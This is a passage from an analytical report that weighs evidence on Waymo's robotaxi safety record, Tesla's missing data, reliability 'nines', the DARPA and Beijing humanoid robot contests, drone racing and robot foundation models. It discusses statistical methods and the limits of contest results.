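2. Count vehicles in crashes, not crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi that drives 100 miles and hits a human-driven car has done no worse than either of them.
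3. Raise the injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), estimates that police never hear of 32% of injury crashes.
4. Give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo's cars drive most, because crash rates differ a good deal within a city.

For its own cars, Waymo uses the crash reports that NHTSA requires from every company running automated vehicles. These reports include any alleged injury, so underreporting is much less of a problem than with human drivers.

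The average US crash involves about 1.8 vehicles, so comparing robotaxi figures that count vehicles with a human benchmark that counts crashes would make robotaxis look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous as they are. Correcting for unreported injuries raises the number of injury crashes expected of human drivers from about 696 to 1,024, which raises Waymo's reduction from 74% to 82%. The benchmark for serious injuries has no such correction.

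### Other studies of the same cars

Kusano and colleagues (2025), all Waymo researchers, published the main peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covers 56.7 million driverless miles to January 2025 and sorts crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer crashes with an injury (95% interval 87–99%) and 91% fewer with an airbag deployment (76–98%). No type of crash was significantly more common with Waymo's cars.

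The reinsurance company Swiss Re worked with Waymo on studies of insurance claims. Claims reflect fault better than crash counts do, because a liability insurer generally pays only when its customer was responsible. In the first study, which covered 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers from the same postal areas and no bodily-injury claims. Human drivers would have had only about four injury claims over that distance, so the zero-failure rule shows only that Waymo's rate was at least 29% lower, although Waymo describes injury claims as "completely eliminated".

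The second study covered 25.3 million miles and provides much stronger evidence. Waymo had nine property-damage claims where human drivers would have had 78, a reduction of 88%, and two bodily-injury claims where they would have had 26, a reduction of 92%. The 95% intervals, calculated from the counts, are roughly 78–95% and 72–99%.

The most useful check on Waymo's figures is a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, described in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute is funded by car insurers, according to NetChoice, a technology trade group. The study used federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. It found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% lower than for human drivers. The crash count implies an uncertainty interval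 of roughly 59–75% for that reduction. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

The results varied by city. IIHS found 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo says that California police records omit many crashes that only damage property, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. That may explain part of the smaller reduction in San Francisco, but Los Angeles is also in California and had a much larger reduction.

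### Objections to the safety record

Critics of Waymo's figures say that too much of the evidence comes from the company or its partners, according to Quartz's summary of the Los Angeles Times. The IIHS study weakens this objection considerably but doesn't remove it, because IIHS also had to rely on Waymo for the number of miles driven. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and Waymo is the only one that publishes its mileage. An error in that number would affect every study of its cars.

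Critics also object that Waymo's cars drive only on city streets that the company has mapped in advance. This limits what the comparison covers but doesn't make it unfair, because the human benchmark covers the same areas. The figures exclude freeways, where California barred Waymo's cars in November 2026, and include almost no driving in snow. The 82% reduction therefore applies to surface streets in five areas and doesn't show how the cars would do in a Minneapolis winter.

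Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, and newer cars crash less whoever drives them. The second Swiss Re study accounted for this by comparing Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The reductions were slightly smaller, at 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

Choosing which drivers to compare with is harder. The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Waymo defends using this average because it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and an Uber might want to know how the robot compares with a sober professional. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used Uber drivers in San Francisco as the benchmark. Over about a million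 driverless miles, Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the Uber drivers. Cruise had significantly more, which pointed to problems that were hard to see from its growing number of rides.

A more technical objection is that Waymo's cars often drive empty, and nobody can be hurt in an empty car. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined all the companies' crash reports together and found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among comparably serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars caused an injury, compared with 66% of those with human-driven cars. When the driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference between 28% and 66%.

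A crude adjustment is to assume that passengers in every car would raise Waymo's injury count in the same proportion, from 183 to about 285. The reduction would then be 72%, which is still large. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment is also 82%. The empty seats probably make the reduction in injuries look somewhat larger than it is, but they can't be the main explanation for it.

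Finally, a driverless car that brakes oddly might cause other drivers to run into it. Waymo's advantage is smallest in rear-end collisions. Its cars were in 88 that caused an injury, compared with 169 expected, and these were nearly half of its injury crashes. But Waymo's cars very rarely hit the car in front. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang studied, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit the car in front, while for human drivers the two are equally common.

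Applying that ratio to Waymo's 88 crashes suggests that other vehicles hit its cars from behind about 78 times, compared with about 85 expected for human drivers. So people run into Waymos at roughly the normal rate, which doesn't suggest that strange braking is a major cause of injuries.

### Dangerous behaviour that crash rates miss

A crash rate leaves out mistakes that don't end in a crash. Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off. In September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta drove around one that had its lights flashing and its stop arm out, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the following month. By late November, Austin's school district had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. At least five came after Waymo sent its cars a software fix.

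Waymo issued a recall of about 3,000 cars in December 2025 to correct the software. More violations followed, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, opened an inquiry of its own. None of the illegal passes the district had counted injured anyone, so they added nothing to Waymo's crash figures. If a child steps in front of the car in only one in several thousand such passes, the harm may not appear in the statistics for years.

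The violations do not prove that Waymo's cars are worse than people at this task. Human drivers often pass stopped school buses illegally, and a fair comparison would need the number of buses that Waymo's cars met and stopped for. As evidence about progress, the total matters less than the fact that the violations continued after Waymo knew what was going wrong and tried a first fix. The same thing later happened with freeway construction zones.

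Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touches the Waymo, because police records of human crashes leave out crashes without contact. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US Route 101 in San Francisco, where it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Other cars drove around it for more than two minutes. Then an SUV trying to do the same hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. No vehicle touched the Waymo. Excluding such crashes treats Waymos and human drivers consistently, but it omits much of the harm that a badly stopped car can cause.

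Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. A moving Waymo hit someone and plausibly shared the blame in only one crash, when it braked from 17 miles per hour and struck a child at 6 miles per hour near a school in Santa Monica. When Waymo's cars contributed to a crash, it was mostly by stopping in the wrong place or staying there too long. In Scottsdale, Arizona, for example, a Waymo ran over the foot of a teenager who had climbed out while it was moving, then stayed on the foot for more than eight minutes.

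### What can be known about Tesla

Tesla reported two injury crashes involving its robotaxis in July 2025 and none from August to mid-March 2026, according to Understanding AI. These counts are nearly useless as evidence of improvement without the distance driven, and Tesla does not publish the mileage needed for a comparison like Waymo's. It also removed most of the important details from its reports to NHTSA, including the descriptions of what happened. Until January 2026, all of its rides had an employee on board who could intervene.

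The zero-failure rule shows how many injury-free miles Tesla would have to disclose. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers in Austin have about 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. To show that its cars do better than that, Tesla would need about 920,000 miles without an injury crash. To show that they match Waymo's rate in Austin, 0.52 per million, it would need nearly 6 million. If the cars had driven only 200,000 miles, an average human driver would have had about a 50% chance of covering the same distance with no injury crashes. On this evidence, Tesla's robotaxis could be much safer than human drivers or considerably more dangerous.

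The Chinese services have the same problem on a larger scale. Baidu's Apollo Go had driven more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, enough for a very informative comparison, but the Chinese government does not release crash data.

### Nines of reliability

Engineers often describe reliability by counting nines. A system that succeeds 99% of the time has two nines, one that succeeds 99.9% of the time has three, and each further nine means a tenth as many failures. In general, the number of nines is −log₁₀ of the failure rate, so fractions are possible. Taking one mile as one attempt, the figures for driving are:

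| What counts as a failure | Failures | Nines per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo stops for remote assistance (California) | 1 in 200 miles | 2.3 |
| Human driver in an injury crash | 3.77 per million miles | 5.4 |
| Waymo in an injury crash | 0.67 per million miles | 6.2 |
| Human driver in a serious-injury crash | 0.21 per million miles | 6.7 |
| Waymo in a serious-injury crash | 0.011 per million miles | 8.0 |

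The same car is 99% or 99.999999% reliable depending on what counts as a failure, so a claim that a robot is "99.9% reliable" means very little until someone specifies the task and the failure. For a car, 99.9% per mile would be excellent if the failures were requests for advice and catastrophic if they were injuries.

Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead Tesla's self-driving software team, has called developing self-driving systems a "march of nines" in which each nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about the same amount of work. On that view, a demonstration that works 90% of the time may look nearly finished but is only the first of many such steps.

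Additional nines are hard to get because the remaining failures are of different kinds from the ones already fixed. Suppose a car's software has one fault that causes an error every 1,000 miles, ten faults that each cause one every 100,000 miles, and a hundred that each cause one every 10 million miles. Together, they cause about 1.1 errors per 1,000 miles. A few days of testing would reveal the most common fault, and fixing it would remove 90% of the errors. The next nine requires fixing ten faults, and a test car might drive for a year or more before encountering any particular one. For the nine after that, engineers must find and fix a hundred faults, most of which a small test fleet would never encounter.

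A large fleet helps a great deal, because 3,000 cars driving 170 miles a day each cover 10 million miles in about 20 days. At that rate, even the rarest faults in the example would appear regularly. But they would appear while the cars were carrying passengers, and some would be faults that nobody had thought to test for. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* reviewed 45 serious crashes from the period up to mid-2025. In the one most clearly attributable to Waymo, the car's front left wheel came off on a street in Austin, a failure unrelated to its software.

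## What robot competitions measure

Waymo's safety record covers hundreds of millions of miles. Robots that walk and handle objects have no comparable record, and much of the public evidence about them comes from contests whose runs last from nine seconds to half an hour. Some of these contests took place long enough ago to check what came of them.

### The DARPA contests

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, set the pattern with four contests:

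| Contest | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Challenge, 2004 | 142 miles of desert | None of 15 finished, and the best covered just over 7 miles |
| Grand Challenge, 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 5 of 23 finished, the fastest in just under 7 hours |
| Urban Challenge, 2007 | About 60 miles of streets with traffic | 6 of 11 finished, the fastest in 4 hours 10 minutes |
| Robotics Challenge, 2015 | 8 disaster-response tasks in an hour | 3 of 23 completed all eight, the fastest in 44 minutes |

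In the desert races, the vehicles drove with nobody aboard and no remote control. In 2005, teams received the route as a list of GPS points about two hours before the start, so the software had to keep to the track and avoid rocks but did not have to choose the route. Carnegie Mellon University's vehicle got farthest in 2004, before getting stuck on an embankment. Nineteen months later, all but one of the 23 starters went farther, and Stanford University won. Anyone who had judged the field by the 2004 result would have badly underestimated it.

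The Urban Challenge took place on a closed air force base in California. The cars had to obey traffic law, merge, park and take turns at junctions, among other robot cars and cars with human drivers. But the course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Carnegie Mellon won, and Google hired leading members of its team and Stanford's for a project that began in 2009 and later became Waymo. In October 2020, 13 years after the Urban Challenge, Waymo first offered the general public rides with nobody at the wheel, in part of the Phoenix area.

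The contest results suggest why it took so long. If the cars' failures came at random, 6 finishers out of 11 over 60 miles implies about one race-ending failure every 100 miles, or 99% reliability per mile. Human drivers avoid injury crashes on more than 99.999% of miles. A race-ending failure is not the same as an injury crash, but a car that has to be rescued every 100 miles is a long way from being usable as a taxi. The contest showed that the task was possible, and most of the remaining work was on reliability and on everything the closed base had left out.

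The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, when people could not safely enter the damaged plant. Each robot had to drive a vehicle, climb out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross or clear rubble, and climb stairs. Human operators guided the robots remotely, but DARPA deliberately interrupted the connection, so the robots needed some ability to act alone. Each team had two attempts on successive days, and the better one counted. The winning robot, from the South Korean university KAIST, could kneel and roll on wheels, which helped it avoid the falls that ended many other runs.

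Humanoid robots still do no routine disaster work. Digit, made by the American company Agility Robotics, was one of the first to be used commercially on a regular basis. It began moving containers in a warehouse in Georgia in 2024, nine years after the Robotics Challenge, and this work was much simpler than the contest's tasks.

### Two years of racing in Beijing

The best-known humanoid contests now take place in Beijing. The half-marathon began in April 2025. The World Humanoid Robot Games, which include running, jumping, football, fighting and simulated jobs, began that August. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) describes how the second Games differed from the first:

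| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 280 | 666 |
| Events | 26 | 51 |
| Of which simulated jobs | 6 | 21 |
| Competition sessions | 487 | 1,301 |
| Time limit, 100 m | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time limit, 400 m | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Time limit, 1,500 m | 40 minutes | 15 minutes |

The number of robots rose from more than 500 to 2,056, according to Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026), which also compares the winning results. With the half-marathon and the men's world records added, they are:

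| | 2025 | 2026 | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 |
| Half-marathon | 2:40:42 | 50:26 | 57:20 (at the time of the race) |
| High jump | 0.96 m, standing | 3.40 m, standing | 2.45 m, with a run-up |

The robots ran between 2.3 and 3.2 times as fast as a year earlier, and several posted fast times. The four finalists in the 400 metres finished between 38.15 and 40.08 seconds, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). Six robots beat the human record in the 1,500 metres, the Beijing newspaper 新京报 reported in *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026).

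The half-marathon's winning robots became more autonomous between 2025 and 2026, which finishing times don't measure. The 2025 winner followed a person running ahead with a signalling device, and its team changed its battery three times. The 2026 winner navigated the course itself.

Comparing robots' running times with human records mostly measures the difference between motors and muscles. The winning robots averaged 11.6 metres per second over 100 metres, 10.5 over 400 and 10.6 over 1,500, while the human records average 10.4, 9.3 and 7.3. The robots beat the human time by about 10% in the 100 metres but by 31% in the 1,500, because people tire within a minute or so of sprinting and a robot with a good battery and cooling system does not.

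Robots were still falling in 2026. In *从“害羞狂奔”到1500米耐力赛，机器人一天多次刷新人类纪录*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, 刘 (2026) recalled that operators ran beside their robots at the first Games and that at least one robot knocked a person over. The same reporter saw several robots fail to finish the 1,500 metres in 2026. Another Yicai article, *百米快过博尔特，难逃“翻车”名场面，机器人离满分还有多远？* (胡, 2026), describes a robot that collapsed when the starting gun went off and one that hit a wall, throwing off sparks, after a 100-metre sprint. Neither article gives the number of falls, so it is unclear how much the rate changed between the two years.

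### Where the extra speed came from

A larger field explains little of the improvement. If running times followed a bell curve, the best of four times as many robots would on average be about half a standard deviation faster. For field size alone to explain the fall of nearly 13 seconds in the winning 100 metres time, the standard deviation would have had to be about 26 seconds, longer than the 2025 winner took to run the race. There were also fewer different designs than teams. The Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, which makes the Tiangong robots that won most of the running events, organised more than 60 teams with nearly 200 robots, according to 北京青年报's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会｜“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026).

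Better hardware explains much more. Han Gang, a motion-control specialist at the centre, told People's Daily that the joints of the centre's robots could exert 300 newton-metres of torque in 2025 and that the whole industry had since moved to stronger ones (*A closer look at second World Humanoid Robot Games*, 2026). He also credited lighter materials and batteries that release energy faster.

The high jump shows the hardware's contribution most clearly. Lifting a robot 3.40 metres takes about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram as lifting it 0.96 metres, and software can't make up for motors and batteries that can't deliver that energy. A robot can gain some height by tucking in its legs, because the referees measure how high the lowest point of its body gets. But tucking can't account for most of the gain, because Tiangong Ultra, which made the 3.40-metre jump, is only 1.80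 metres tall.

Software determines how well a robot uses its motors. Engineers usually train a robot to run by reinforcement learning in simulation. They give a neural network control of a virtual robot's joints, reward it for speed, and penalize it for falling or wasting energy. At first the virtual robot falls over. Over an enormous number of attempts, the network is adjusted slightly toward whatever earned more reward, until the virtual robot can run. The engineers then copy the network onto the real robot. During training, they often vary the virtual robot's weight and the floor's grip so that the network can cope with differences between the simulation and reality.

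This method can produce movements that nobody designed. Tiangong Omni, a robot less than 1.4 metres tall, won the 400 metres for small robots while leaning far forward with its hands in front of its face. The engineers had started with a human arm swing, but Han explained in Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) that swinging the arms quickly overheats the shoulder joints. The simulation produced a posture that puts less load on those joints.

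Perception improved as well. Most of the self-navigating robots at the first Games used cameras to follow the white lines on the track, and many drifted out of their lanes. In 2026, self-navigating robots compared readings from a head-mounted sensor with a three-dimensional map of the hall, which gave their position to within centimetres, according to 新京报's *机器人如何完成一场自主奔跑？* (2026). This probably did more to keep them in their lanes than to make them faster, though a robot has to stay in its lane to run safely at 11 metres per second.

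Teams also prepared their robots for particular races, so the times overstate what a robot straight from the factory could do. Tiangong Omni was much slower a month before the Games, and its engineers spent that month improving its power, cooling and weight. An investor who attended told 刘 that robots specially prepared for the event usually do better.

Running the 2026 software on a 2025 robot, and the 2025 software on a 2026 robot, would separate these causes, but nobody has published such a test. Without it, the claim that AI made the robots two and a half times as fast is a guess. The table tennis event came closest to isolating software, because all 12 teams used the same robot. It was 1.73 metres tall and had about 0.3 seconds to see the ball, predict its path and swing, according to *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026). Teams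 had less than three months to train, and 2026 was the event's first year. If the organisers keep the same robot next time, any improvement will be good evidence of better software.

### What "fully autonomous" meant

The organisers of the World Humanoid Robot Games tightened the rules on remote control in 2026. They made the 100 metres fully autonomous in April and extended this to the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the relay in June, according to 阳 (2026), *机器人“全自主”奔跑！世界人形机器人运动会再升级*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua. The official rules required full autonomy in every competitive event except the two obstacle races.

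"Fully autonomous" applied only to the run between the start and the finish. Each robot's operator heard the starting gun and sent a command to run, so a false start was a human error. The robot then steered and balanced by itself along a planned path. After the finish line, officials reminded the operators over an intercom to stop their robots remotely, and mats at the end of the 100-metre track protected robots that didn't stop in time.

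The robots' speed was part of the reason for the new rule. In 2025, the winner of the 100 metres averaged 4.7 metres per second, slow enough for a fit operator to jog behind with a controller. Chen Bin, who was in charge of the track events, told 新京报 that operators could no longer keep up in 2026. A robot running faster than Usain Bolt has to steer itself unless someone follows it in a vehicle or controls it from the stands.

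The map also limits what the races show about navigation, because following a planned path through a hall the team has already scanned is much easier than finding a way through an unfamiliar one. Still, robots that use a map can work in places without painted lines, which is why 刘 considers the change more important for practical work than the winning times. Waymo's cars depend on detailed maps too, but they also have to handle everything the maps don't show.

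The official rule seems to have had at least one more exception. Two weeks before the Games, 北京日报's *世界人形机器人运动会｜机器人自由搏击高度还原真人规则* (2026) reported that teams in freestyle fighting could choose between wireless remote control, partial autonomy and full autonomy. They could also put a person in a motion-capture suit and have the robot copy the person's movements. A robot that won a fight this way showed balance and strength, but the person in the suit chose its tactics.

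### Why a sprint record is weak evidence of judgement

A sprint barely requires judgement, which is the ability to choose sensibly between actions when the situation is unclear. The lane is empty, the robot knows the route in advance, and the goal never changes. The software has to make very fast corrections to keep the robot balanced, which is a hard problem, but it never has to decide what to do. A robot with no judgement could run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, so the record is very weak evidence of how much judgement robots have.

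Adding a second robot makes the race much harder. The 4 × 100 metre relay used no baton, and a handover counted once the two robots' bodies overlapped anywhere within a 30-metre zone. 王, 魏 and 张 (2026), in *看机器人表演“无实物”接力赛*, reported for the state broadcaster CCTV that only one of the 22 teams that entered, Tiangong, completed a valid race. Its time was 2 minutes and 20.79 seconds, nearly four times as long as one Tiangong robot took to run 400 metres alone. The lanes were only 2.1 metres wide, so large robots could easily collide at a handover. Some of the 21 failures may have been ordinary falls, but the contrast with the individual races is large.

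Another example comes from the fights, where some robots got up after being knocked down but could not find their opponents and wandered out of the arena, according to Zhang and Chen. Getting up quickly after a heavy blow is a remarkable physical ability that engineers can train in simulation, much as they train running, but finding the opponent again is a different problem.

The obstacle race might look like a better test. The winner needed 4 minutes and 11.44 seconds for 400 metres, compared with 38.15 seconds for the winner on the flat track. A reader could conclude that obstacles make robots 6.6 times slower. But the two races differed in several ways:

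| | Flat 400 m | Obstacle 400 m |
|---|---|---|
| Winning time | 38.15 s | 4:11.44 |
| Robot | Tiangong Ultra, 1.80 m tall | Tiangong Omni, under 1.4 m tall |
| Control | Autonomous after the start | Human operator |
| Obstacles | None | 16, including a high platform, tyres and a crawl tunnel |

*捂脸跑“娇羞机器人”再夺400米障碍赛冠军* (胡, 2026) reports that the obstacle winner was a Tiangong Omni, so the fairer comparison is with the same model's time of 45.66 seconds on the flat track. The obstacle course took 5.5 times as long, which is about 13 extra seconds for each of the 16 obstacles. The rules allowed a robot to skip some obstacles after a failed first attempt, with a penalty of two and a half minutes each, so the winner could have skipped at most one.

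The obstacle race also provides little evidence about machine judgement, because human operators controlled all the robots in the final, according to CCTV's report *视频丨从“会走”到“能爬” 机器人400米障碍赛24日完赛* (央视新闻, 2026). In the report, Chen praises how well people and robots worked together. The robots' software probably handled balance and foot placement while the operators chose where to go and when. The organisers had also dropped the scoring adjustment for the method of control in obstacle races, so a team gained nothing directly by letting its robot navigate. Many capable teams still chose to keep a person in charge, which is some evidence that they did not trust their robots to get through alone.

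### Drone racing

Drone racing tests perception more heavily. In August 2023, a team at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that its autonomous drone, Swift, had raced three human champions. The drones flew three laps through seven square gates at up to about 100 kilometres per hour. The human pilots steered by video from their drones' cameras, while Swift used its own camera and motion sensors and did all its computing on board.

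One neural network located the corners of the gates in each image. The software compared them with a map of the track to estimate the drone's position and speed, and a second network turned that estimate into commands for thrust and rotation. The researchers trained the second network in simulation, then used recordings of real flights to correct the simulation's errors and trained the network further. It needed less than an hour of training on a desktop computer.

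Swift won 15 of 25 races, and its fastest lap was half a second faster than the best human lap. If Swift and the champions were evenly matched, Swift would win at least 15 races about one time in five, so the wins alone don't prove that it was better than they were, but they are strong evidence that it was about as good. Swift also reacted faster, in about 40 milliseconds compared with about 220 for a human pilot.

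In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a knockout tournament against human champions in Abu Dhabi. The Delft team did not build the course or choose the conditions, which removed one of the main doubts about the Zurich result.

Both drones had to see and react extremely well, but only within a narrow setting. The gates were in known places and a fixed order, and the only other thing in the air was an opponent. The Zurich researchers noted that Swift could fail if the lighting differed much from its training conditions. Swift also had not learned to carry on after a crash, as human pilots often could if their drone still worked. A search-and-rescue drone would regularly meet changed lighting and damaged rotors, and it would also have to decide where to look.

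### Events that resemble work

The 21 simulated jobs at the 2026 Games are closer to what people want humanoids for. In the shop event, a robot had to collect the items on a delivery order, find and fill gaps on the shelves, and put back two products that customers had left in the wrong place. An organiser stressed in 中国之声's *向上攀登、向下扎根！这届人形机器人运动会精彩纷呈* (2026), a report from China's national radio, that nobody reset the robot between the three parts. In the factory event, a robot had to carry four boxes to shelves of different heights, sort four kinds of packaged parts, and insert valves into an engine's cylinder head, which requires precision of around a millimetre.

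The household event was the longest, at up to 30 minutes. The robot tidied up, loaded a washing machine, and folded and hung clothes. Partway through, a voice announced that a parcel had arrived, and the robot had to fetch it and then resume the interrupted task where it had left off. This tests judgement and memory far more than a sprint does.

The reports don't give human times, so comparing the robots with people requires estimates. The team LinkerBot won the power-tool event by installing 18 screws in five minutes without human help, or one every 17 seconds. An experienced assembly worker would probably take 5 to 8 seconds per screw, including picking it up, so the robot would be working at roughly a third to a half of human speed. That would be fast enough for some factories if the robot could work all night without dropping screws, but a five-minute test doesn't show whether it can.

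The car-charging event had a 30-minute time limit for plugging in three vehicles. A driver normally plugs in one in under a minute, so the limit suggests how slow the organisers expected some robots to be.

Teams could teleoperate their robots in these events, but a teleoperated run counted half as much as an autonomous one. If two teams tied, the autonomous one ranked higher. Most teams still chose teleoperation, according to *横扫最难赛场，复核满分，银河通用无遥操出战100%夺冠*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网.

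The weighting makes that choice informative. Suppose a team expects to earn 80 of 100 possible points with a person controlling the robot, which the rules reduce to 40. If it only wants the highest average score, it should let the robot work alone when it expects more than 40 points that way. If such a team chooses teleoperation, it must expect the robot to score less than half as much on its own as under human control. Some teams had other reasons. One competitor told 雷峰网 that losing half the points was better than having the robot freeze or wreck the kitchen, and a team worried about damaging an expensive machine may choose teleoperation even when its software is fairly good. But most teams would probably not have given up half their points if they had trusted their software.

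The same rule makes the medals harder to interpret. An autonomous robot that earns 55 points beats a teleoperated robot that earns a perfect 100, because the rule reduces the teleoperated robot's score to 50. So a gold medal for an autonomous team does not show that its robot performed as well as a teleoperated one.

The company Galbot won the household, restaurant and shop events with autonomous robots. In the restaurant event, its robot had to pick up food with tongs, heat it in a microwave with a dial timer and deliver a drink. It finished in 6 minutes and 55 seconds without a mistake, according to an article in 雷峰网. The article is close to an advertisement for Galbot, but Yicai and Global Times also reported the three wins.

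Galbot's results are probably the strongest evidence from the Games about useful AI, because the tasks were long and varied and the robots had no human help. But they provide little information about reliability. One perfect run is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. If all three winning runs were perfect and are counted as three tries at the same kind of task, the lower limit rises only to 37%. Even that limit is too generous, because Galbot was singled out from many teams after the results were known. Measuring success rates in real homes and factories would require many more attempts, in places the robot has not prepared for.

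### How much weight contest results deserve

Contests have advantages over the videos that robot companies release. Every team follows the same rules on the same day, and a referee keeps the time. The 2026 Games had 223 referees. A company can leave failed attempts out of a video, but Tiangong Ultra hit the barrier in front of a crowd. Public failures also give outsiders some idea of how common failure is. In the relay, 21 of 22 teams failed to complete a valid race, a failure rate that no company would have volunteered. The organisers also released more than 2,500 hours of training and competition data, which other researchers can study.

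The winner's performance in a contest is weak evidence of how well the typical robot performs. If eight equally fast sprinting robots each fall in half of their races, each has a one-in-eight chance of getting through a three-round competition without falling. The chance that at least one of them does so is about 66%, so the champion would usually be a robot that had not fallen in the contest, even though it falls in half of its races overall.

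The published records are also the best of several attempts. Tiangong Ultra's fastest 100-metre times at the Games went from 9.39 to 9.34, 9.32, 8.86 and 8.64 seconds over five days. The robot actually ran each of these times, and all five beat Bolt's record, so reporting only the best runs barely weakens the claim that it is fast. Such reporting is much more misleading about how often a robot succeeds. The 2015 Robotics Challenge had the same weakness, because it ranked teams by the better of two runs.

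Organisers also choose tasks that robots can just about do and that people enjoy watching. This leaves out much of ordinary work, such as repeating one task for eight hours with nobody to replace an overheated joint. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen, told Zhang and Chen that a very fast sprint does not prove that a robot could work reliably through a factory shift.

The organisers in Beijing also have an interest in the outcome. The city government co-hosted the event, and a company that leases robots helped run it, according to 新京报's *机器人运动会全自主项目占多数，机器人比拼靠“真技术”* (2026). The organisers invited factories and hotels to watch and hoped that medals would lead to orders. This gives them a reason to publicise the records more than the falls. It doesn't make the times false, since teams from 16 countries took part and thousands of people could see the races.

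Most of the detailed reporting comes from Chinese state media, and some of it is wrong. Global Times gave the relay winner's time as 4:11.44, which was the winning time in the obstacle race. Its *Tiangong Ultra resets 100m mark at 8.64s as humanoid robot games close* (2026) put the best 100-metre time of 2025 at "over 12 seconds", but China Daily's *Multiple machines beat human records at second World Humanoid Robot Games* (2026) and several other reports give 21.50 seconds. Both mistakes understate the robots' progress, so they seem to come from haste rather than propaganda.

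By contrast, the claim that nearly all competitive events were fully autonomous overstates the robots' autonomy. People's Daily repeated it after the Games without mentioning the fighters' remote controls. Unless the fighting rules changed in the last two weeks, anyone who relied on that account would have credited the robots with decisions that people made.

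## Whether a demonstrated skill transfers to new places and objects

Galbot's robot won the household event in Beijing autonomously. A buyer would mostly want to know whether it could do the same chores in an unfamiliar home.

*Transfer* is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the system's training. It comes in grades. Suppose engineers have trained a robot to put one blue mug into one dishwasher:

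| What is new | Example |
|---|---|
| Position | The same mug stands 20 centimetres farther to the left |
| Object | A wine glass stands there instead |
| Room | The robot works in another kitchen, with a different dishwasher |
| Task | The robot has to empty the dishwasher and fill the cupboard |

Researchers also test whether a skill carries over to a different robot.

The grades are not always in order of difficulty. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that robot models usually cope worse with a moved camera or a new starting position than with new lighting or a new background. A robot that works in a freshly painted kitchen could fail after somebody knocks its camera. A change of object can matter just as much. In *ManipScope* (2026), a model called AHA-WAM had 100 attempts at each of several placing tasks. It put a box of tea on a scale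 52 times and on a stand 47 times but never in a skillet, a failure that a video of the scale task would not have shown.

### How robot foundation models learn

Most of the best results in handling objects now come from *robot foundation models*, which engineers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to control robots on particular tasks. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the approach to RT-2, a Google model of July 2023 that turned a language model able to read images into one that generated robot motions. The usual recipe has three steps:

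1. Engineers start with a model that has already learned from images and text on the web. It can recognise a spatula but has never moved one.
2. They train it on recordings of many robots doing many tasks. Each example contains camera images, the positions of the robot's joints, an instruction such as "open the fridge door", and the motion that followed. The model predicts a short burst of motion, and training nudges the prediction toward the recorded one.
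3. They fine-tune the model on recordings of the one task they want it to do.

Models perform much better when they train on robot recordings before fine-tuning. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the robotics company Physical Intelligence tried the "Robot Olympics", a set of household challenges that an outside roboticist had proposed. The company's fine-tuned model succeeded in 52% of attempts and, on average, completed 72% of a task. An ordinary vision-language model that the company fine-tuned without the earlier training on robot recordings never succeeded and, on average, completed 9% of a task.

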